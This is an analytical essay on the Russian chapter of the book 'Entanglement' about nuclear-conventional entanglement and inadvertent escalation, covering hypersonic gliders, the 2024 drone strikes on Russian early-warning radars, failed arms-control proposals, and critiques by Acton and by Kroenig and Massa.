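Russia was the first country to deploy an intercontinental glider, the nuclear-armed Avangard, which entered service in December 2019. In the Russian chapter of *Entanglement*, this was the kind of weapon expected to carry a limited strike through American defences. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter from the Russian research institute PIR Center, hypersonic weapons could make deterrence less stable by threatening an opponent's nuclear forces, but also more stable by making retaliation more certain. Countries that trust gliders to get through defences might accept fewer warheads.

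The United States faces a similar warning problem. Stein reports that Russia's new Sarmat ICBM can carry Avangard gliders and can send warheads over Antarctica, away from the American radars that face north. In May 2026 Russia announced the missile's second successful test.

### Cyber attack

The chapter has only one paragraph on cyber attack, on the grounds that secrecy makes it impossible to say anything specific. It describes nuclear command systems as probably safe because they are isolated and well protected. The radio links to satellites, especially warning satellites, are more vulnerable, and an attacker could cut them or use them to create a false warning. The chapter recommends that the great powers agree on rules for detecting such attacks, sharing information and jointly identifying the attacker.

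They think terrorists or rogue states are more likely to try this than a great power, because the consequences could include nuclear war. But that argument assumes that governments act rationally, an assumption they criticise Russian strategists for making. It also overlooks the kind of accident the chapter is about. A great power might break into a satellite network to disrupt conventional operations without realising that the same network carried warning data.

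### The radar attacks of May 2024

In late May 2024 Ukraine attacked two of Russia's early-warning radar stations with drones. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of the two radars at Armavir, in southern Russia. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) describes ground photographs showing severe damage to both radar buildings. The other station, at Orsk near Kazakhstan, is about 1,500 kilometres from what was then Ukrainian-controlled territory. It had signs of fire around it but no visible damage to the radar.

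An unnamed Ukrainian intelligence source said the radar stations at Armavir and Orsk monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. This is plausible only for Armavir. Acton wrote in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024) that the Armavir radar could probably detect some of the ballistic missiles Ukraine fired at targets in and around Crimea, but that Orsk was too far away to help Russia in the war. He thought even Armavir's military benefit was likely modest, because Ukraine's missiles had been getting through while the radar was working.

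The United States officially told Ukraine of its concern, and an unnamed American official warned that damage to the radars could hurt strategic stability. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to prevent the attacks. Rogozin, by then a senator, had already suggested that the United States might have known about them or even directed them. The strikes arguably met the condition for nuclear use that Russia had added in 2020. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, and Acton had thought it unlikely that it would, because such a response would be disproportionate.

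Events at Armavir followed the first half of the chapter's scenario. A country fighting a conventional war attacked part of its opponent's nuclear warning system, probably for conventional reasons, and a prominent Russian politician suspected the United States. But Moscow did not treat the damage as the start of a disarming strike. Ukraine could not have carried one out, which was also true when it attacked the bomber bases a year later. Both stations also face south, and Russia still had other radars. An American attack on the radars that watch the northern approaches would be a much harder test of Moscow's restraint, especially if Russia had just lost satellites as well.

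In its account of the situation in autumn 2025, PIR Center includes early-warning radars among the targets of Ukrainian drones but gives no dates or places. The May 2024 strikes remain the best documented. PIR Center concludes that attacks on strategic targets do not automatically lead to nuclear escalation. *Early warning* lists both Armavir radars as operational in 2026, although it was still unclear in August whether they had resumed work.

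### What became of the proposals

The Russian chapter in "Entanglement" proposes that the successor to New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, count intercontinental gliders whether they are nuclear or conventional. This would have limited the number of American gliders available for a disarming strike. New START covered Russia's Avangard glider in practice, because Russia launches it on an existing type of ICBM, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and has no successor.

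In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. Six months after the treaty expired, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had refused to hold talks under current conditions.

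President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

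The Russian chapter in "Entanglement" proposed banning shorter-range land-based gliders under an extended Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 treaty prohibited American and Russian ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It ended in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew. Russia then proposed a moratorium on deploying such missiles, but PIR Center counts that as a failure too, and in August 2025 Moscow announced that it no longer felt bound by the moratorium.

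The third proposal was to limit tests of dedicated anti-satellite weapons. According to the chapter, air-defence and missile-defence interceptors could not reach the high orbits used by warning satellites, so a test limit could protect those satellites without restricting missile defence. No such agreement exists. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a ground-launched missile, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The test took place in low orbit, so it did not show that Russia could reach the warning satellites. Stein points out that New START's expiry also removed a ban on interfering with the satellites that each side used to monitor the other's nuclear forces.

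The chapter's conclusions leave out a more direct remedy Dvorkin proposed in 2015. He wanted the two presidents to give up launching on warning and stop practising it in exercises. He admitted that neither side could initially verify such a promise, but argued that it would not weaken deterrence because each country had enough forces able to survive a first strike. The promise would reduce the danger of a false alarm without a treaty on gliders or satellites, but Russia would have to accept that it might lose many of its silo-based missiles before it could respond.

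## How the chapter was received and disputed

James Acton, who edited the volume, was also the first to interpret the Russian chapter. In the closing chapter, he called Moscow and Beijing's neglect of unintended escalation "perhaps the single most important observation" in the book. He thought the assumption that escalation is always deliberate made accidents more likely, because leaders who hold it have little reason to take precautions in peacetime and tend to assume the worst about ambiguous events in wartime.

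Acton also noticed that Russian experts with government ties were openly advocating limited strategic strikes, which Western analysts without access to classified information seemed to have missed. This made the chapter useful as a report on a Russian debate, whether or not its assessment of the dangers was correct.

Acton considered it unusual that both the Russian and the Chinese authors recognised that attacks by their own countries could cause escalation. The Russian authors gave the example of a conventional strike on American radars in Britain, Greenland or Alaska. Russia could carry out such a strike, but the radars warn of nuclear attack as well as supporting missile defence. Still, both teams wrote mostly about the risks that American weapons create.

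The Russian and Chinese authors differed sharply over cyber attacks. Zhao and Li reported that Chinese analysts worry a great deal about intrusions into nuclear command systems, and argued that discovering one could lead to escalation even if the intruder only wanted to spy. The Russian authors thought the direct links to nuclear forces were probably safe. Acton found this difference hard to explain. Because other Russian analysts had written so little on the subject, he thought they probably agreed with the Russian authors, but he didn't know whether the government and the military did. He suggested that American diplomats might have to begin by asking whether Moscow saw a problem at all.

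Acton recommended that both governments study three of the Russian chapter's arms-control proposals, but he considered unilateral steps more realistic. Each government could teach its crisis decision-makers about inadvertent escalation and consider the risk when buying weapons and planning wars. These steps require no treaty or trust, but a government must believe that the risk exists before it will take them, so Acton doubted that Moscow or Beijing would act.

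### From the chapter to the wider literature

The Carnegie Moscow Center published the Russian chapter separately on 8 November 2017. Three weeks later, Arbatov and Acton (2017) discussed it in Washington at a Carnegie event titled *Non-nuclear Weapons and the Risk of Nuclear War*. Part of the argument was already familiar to American specialists. Carnegie Endowment (2019) traces the word "entanglement" to the political scientist John Steinbruner, who pointed out in 2000 that Russia's early-warning radars would be close to any fighting in Central Europe.

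The chapter's influence after 2017 is easiest to trace through citations, though many of these are to the volume as a whole. The best-known academic work to come out of the project is Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), an article in *International Security*. The Russian chapter dealt mainly with what Moscow would fear if American weapons hit Russian forces. Acton's main example was an attack on American early-warning systems, and he described two ways it could lead Washington to escalate.

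He called one of them "misinterpreted warning". Russia or China might destroy an American warning satellite to help its own conventional missiles get past regional defences, and Washington might conclude that the attacker was clearing the way for a nuclear strike.

The other, the damage-limitation window, could arise even if Washington did not expect a nuclear attack soon. If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it could and intercept the rest. This would take very good C3I, for example to find mobile missiles. If conventional attacks were degrading those systems, American leaders might fear losing this option soon and act while they still had it. They might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China, or make nuclear threats. In a preface added later, Acton explained that he did not think a damage-limitation operation would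 work, but he worried that leaders might not understand how ineffective it would be.

These mechanisms are Acton's, though the volume contains hints of one of them, misinterpreted warning. Zhao and Li wrote that Washington might mistake an attack on its satellites for preparations for a nuclear strike intended to frighten the United States rather than disarm it. The Russian authors came close to the same idea when they noted that a limited strategic strike might first require disabling the opponent's warning satellites.

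The Russian chapter's material is easier to recognise in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018), a short Carnegie paper with no Russian co-author. The paper repeats the chapter's three arms-control proposals and both versions of the limited strike, retaliatory and pre-emptive.

A year later, Acton returned to the subject in *For Better or for Worse*. Its only endnote cites his own 2018 article, but the essay bears on the Russian chapter, whose authors expected both sides to spare warning satellites in a conventional war. Acton pointed out that if the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russia would use its warning satellites to detect them, which would give Washington a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war.

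*The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a 2021 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paper by Bahney and Péczeli, also cites the volume. They wrote it for a study supporting US Strategic Command, which operates American nuclear forces. The paper does not single out the Russian chapter, but its explanations of why Russia's nuclear and conventional forces share bases and why Russian strategists underestimate accidents clearly come from that chapter.

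Bahney and Péczeli disagree with the Russian authors about the main danger. They are much less worried about shared bases, because they think Moscow would probably understand that an attack on a mostly conventional base need not be the start of a strategic attack. They worry more about cyber and anti-satellite attacks on command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Such attacks could tempt leaders early in a crisis because they can be reversible, kill nobody directly and stay out of public view. Bahney and Péczeli propose that each country set up a team within its military staff to advise leaders on escalation and object to dangerous plans.

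Researchers on artificial intelligence have also made some use of the chapter. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, 2023), which compares American and Russian discourse, lists it among its references. Topychkanov later moved to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where he worked with Boulanin and Saalman on a report about AI and nuclear risk.

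### The case against entanglement theory

Kroenig and Massa (2021) make the most direct challenge in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, a paper for the Atlantic Council. They list the Russian chapter among the most important contributions to entanglement theory but consider the theory weak. They argue that its supporters write vaguely about pressures and spirals without explaining why a leader would decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

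Kroenig and Massa find that most of these accounts rest on one argument, usually called "use it or lose it", that a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons will fire them first. They call this a false choice because the government could also surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons or attack in space and cyberspace. It could send its submarines to sea, disperse its mobile missiles, or put its forces on alert and hope that the other side backs down.

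Kroenig and Massa argue that a nuclear strike would be worse than almost any of these, because the United States could absorb it and retaliate with the very attack the vulnerable government wanted to avoid. Striking first might make sense if it could disarm the opponent, but no one could expect to disarm the United States. They add that nearly all deterrence theorists think it illogical to attack a country that can retaliate. If that reasoning restrains leaders in general, Kroenig and Massa see no reason why it should fail when some of a country's own weapons are in danger.

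They also reverse the roles, noting that Russia regularly flies nuclear-capable bombers near NATO countries and arguing that no serious Western analyst would want an American president to respond with nuclear weapons. They conclude that theorists should not expect Russian or Chinese leaders to be more reckless.

The country under attack might not have time for such a response anyway. Kroenig and Massa imagine a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour that is 100 kilometres away when radar detects it. The country would have six minutes to identify the aircraft, inform its leaders, reach a decision and launch. With stealth aircraft, it might have no warning.

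They even think entanglement could make war less likely, for three reasons. Dual-use missiles give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder. A country that is losing some of its nuclear forces might give in rather than escalate. And leaders who believe that attacks on dual-use forces are dangerous may avoid them.

Their historical evidence comes from conflicts that involved nuclear-capable aircraft but did not lead to nuclear use. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought nuclear-capable American bombers while American leaders were making nuclear threats. In 1991 the United States attacked Iraq with dual-capable bombers and cruise missiles and destroyed much of its command system, yet Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. India used Mirage 2000 fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, in fighting with Pakistan in 1999, 2002 and 2019.

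Kroenig and Massa conclude that the United States should keep building dual-use weapons and targeting those of its opponents. They write that it should warn opponents to expect attacks on these weapons, and that opponents worried by this can separate their nuclear and conventional forces.

### How far the criticism reaches

Kroenig and Massa distinguish two dangers: a country might escalate because someone attacks its dual-use forces, or because it mistakes an approaching conventional weapon for a nuclear one. They cite the Russian chapter specifically for the second danger. The Russian authors discuss that danger, but they are more concerned with attacks on nuclear forces and C3I.

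The objection to "use it or lose it" misses much of the Russian authors' argument, because a limited strategic strike would leave Russia with most of its arsenal to threaten a larger attack. Kroenig and Massa accept that this could give Russia leverage, writing that "a state like Russia, with a survivable nuclear force" can credibly threaten limited nuclear war. They object to limited strikes by countries whose forces are vulnerable. The Russian authors think most of Russia's arsenal would survive a conventional attack, in which case the objection doesn't apply to Russia.

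This concession is about threats and does not mean that Kroenig and Massa expect Russia to carry one out. They could also reply that a planned limited strike is deliberate escalation, unrelated to entanglement. They make a similar point about North Korea, which might use nuclear weapons to stop an invasion. The reply has some merit, since the Russian authors use "entanglement" very broadly, but changing the label would not make the strike less likely.

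The two sides also largely agree that such a strike would be unwise. The Russian authors expect it to end in general nuclear war. Kroenig and Massa infer from dangers of this kind that leaders would hold back, and the Russian authors say strategists in Moscow reason the same way. Kroenig and Massa remark that irrational leaders might launch for any reason, "including because it is Tuesday". But a president who believes a doctrine that overrates limited strikes and launches one is making a specific and predictable mistake, and military writers have been recommending such strikes in print.

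False alarms are a different problem. Deterrence theory advises leaders not to start a nuclear war against an opponent who can retaliate, but it also requires them to be willing to retaliate once they believe a nuclear attack has begun. A Russian president who launched nuclear missiles because of a false warning would be following the theory on wrong information. The six-minute example doesn't rule this out, because satellites could detect the launch of an intercontinental glider long before it arrived. Russia's practice of waiting for radar confirmation, which the authors acknowledge, is a better reason to doubt that this would happen.

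Some alternatives to nuclear use also carry risks. Acton and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that if Russia dispersed its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or made nuclear threats, Washington might think Russia was about to strike first. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that higher alert levels could plausibly cause an accident and that this may deserve more study.

Their claim that entanglement can be stabilising fits China better than Russia. Dual-use missiles give the United States more targets to hit in China, but mooring a Russian nuclear submarine beside an ordinary warship does not give it another base to hit. Their argument from caution is also hard to reconcile with their advice. If fear of escalation protects dual-use forces, an American policy of openly targeting those forces would remove some of that protection.

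The historical record is the most persuasive part of Kroenig and Massa's 2021 paper, and later events have strengthened it. Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers and early-warning radars hit strategic forces directly, so they are closer to the Russian authors' scenario than anything in the paper. But Kroenig and Massa admit that nuclear powers have never fought a large war with each other, and that no dual-use weapons have plausibly been able to disarm a nuclear power. Past restraint is therefore better evidence about isolated attacks than about a long American air campaign.

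The policy dispute continues in War on the Rocks, where *Two Myths about Counterforce* argues that the United States should stop targeting opponents' nuclear forces, command systems and leaders. It says enough Russian and Chinese forces could survive such attacks to make them pointless, but the fear of losing weapons could still push either country into limited nuclear use.

### Whose perspective it is

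Acton thought it quite unusual for Russian experts to express serious concern about inadvertent escalation. The chapter is therefore a poor guide to how worried Moscow is about such escalation. Its authors also disagree with much of the strategic thinking they describe, and the chapter is more representative where it reports what other strategists fear. Russia Matters similarly reports that many senior Russian military strategists worry that their country might be unable to defend itself against NATO or deter it by threatening nuclear retaliation.

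Arbatov repeated the argument, with the same silo figures, in slides for a January 2018 lecture at ISODARCO, a disarmament school in Italy. He put a question mark after "ICBM silos" in his list of targets for conventional weapons. He also explained more clearly what had changed since the Cold War. Planners used to expect a massive conventional attack to lead first to the use of tactical nuclear weapons, then medium-range ones and finally strategic ones. Now a local conflict could lead straight to conventional strikes on strategic forces, and from there to all-out nuclear war.

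In the slides, Arbatov went further than the chapter in his recommendations to governments. He proposed ten principles of strategic stability, beginning with a new definition under which Russia and the United States should remove the incentives for any first use of nuclear weapons, as well as for a disarming first strike, because even limited use is "inherently escalatory". This is hard to reconcile with Russian doctrine, which allows first use. He also called for verifiable bans or limits on cyber weapons that threaten strategic C3I, although the chapter had treated cyber attack as a lesser danger.

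By 2023 Arbatov was applying the argument to the war in Ukraine, but he still saw negotiation as the remedy. While New START was in force, Antonov of Reuters reported that Arbatov had urged Moscow and Washington to preserve the treaty, resume talks after the war and later bring in China, Britain and France. Arbatov warned at the Moscow conference that without dialogue the world could slide into "nuclear chaos". Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov then used the same phrase and said that preventing it was a common task. He also said that Russia's recent work on nuclear deterrence would keep the country secure for decades.
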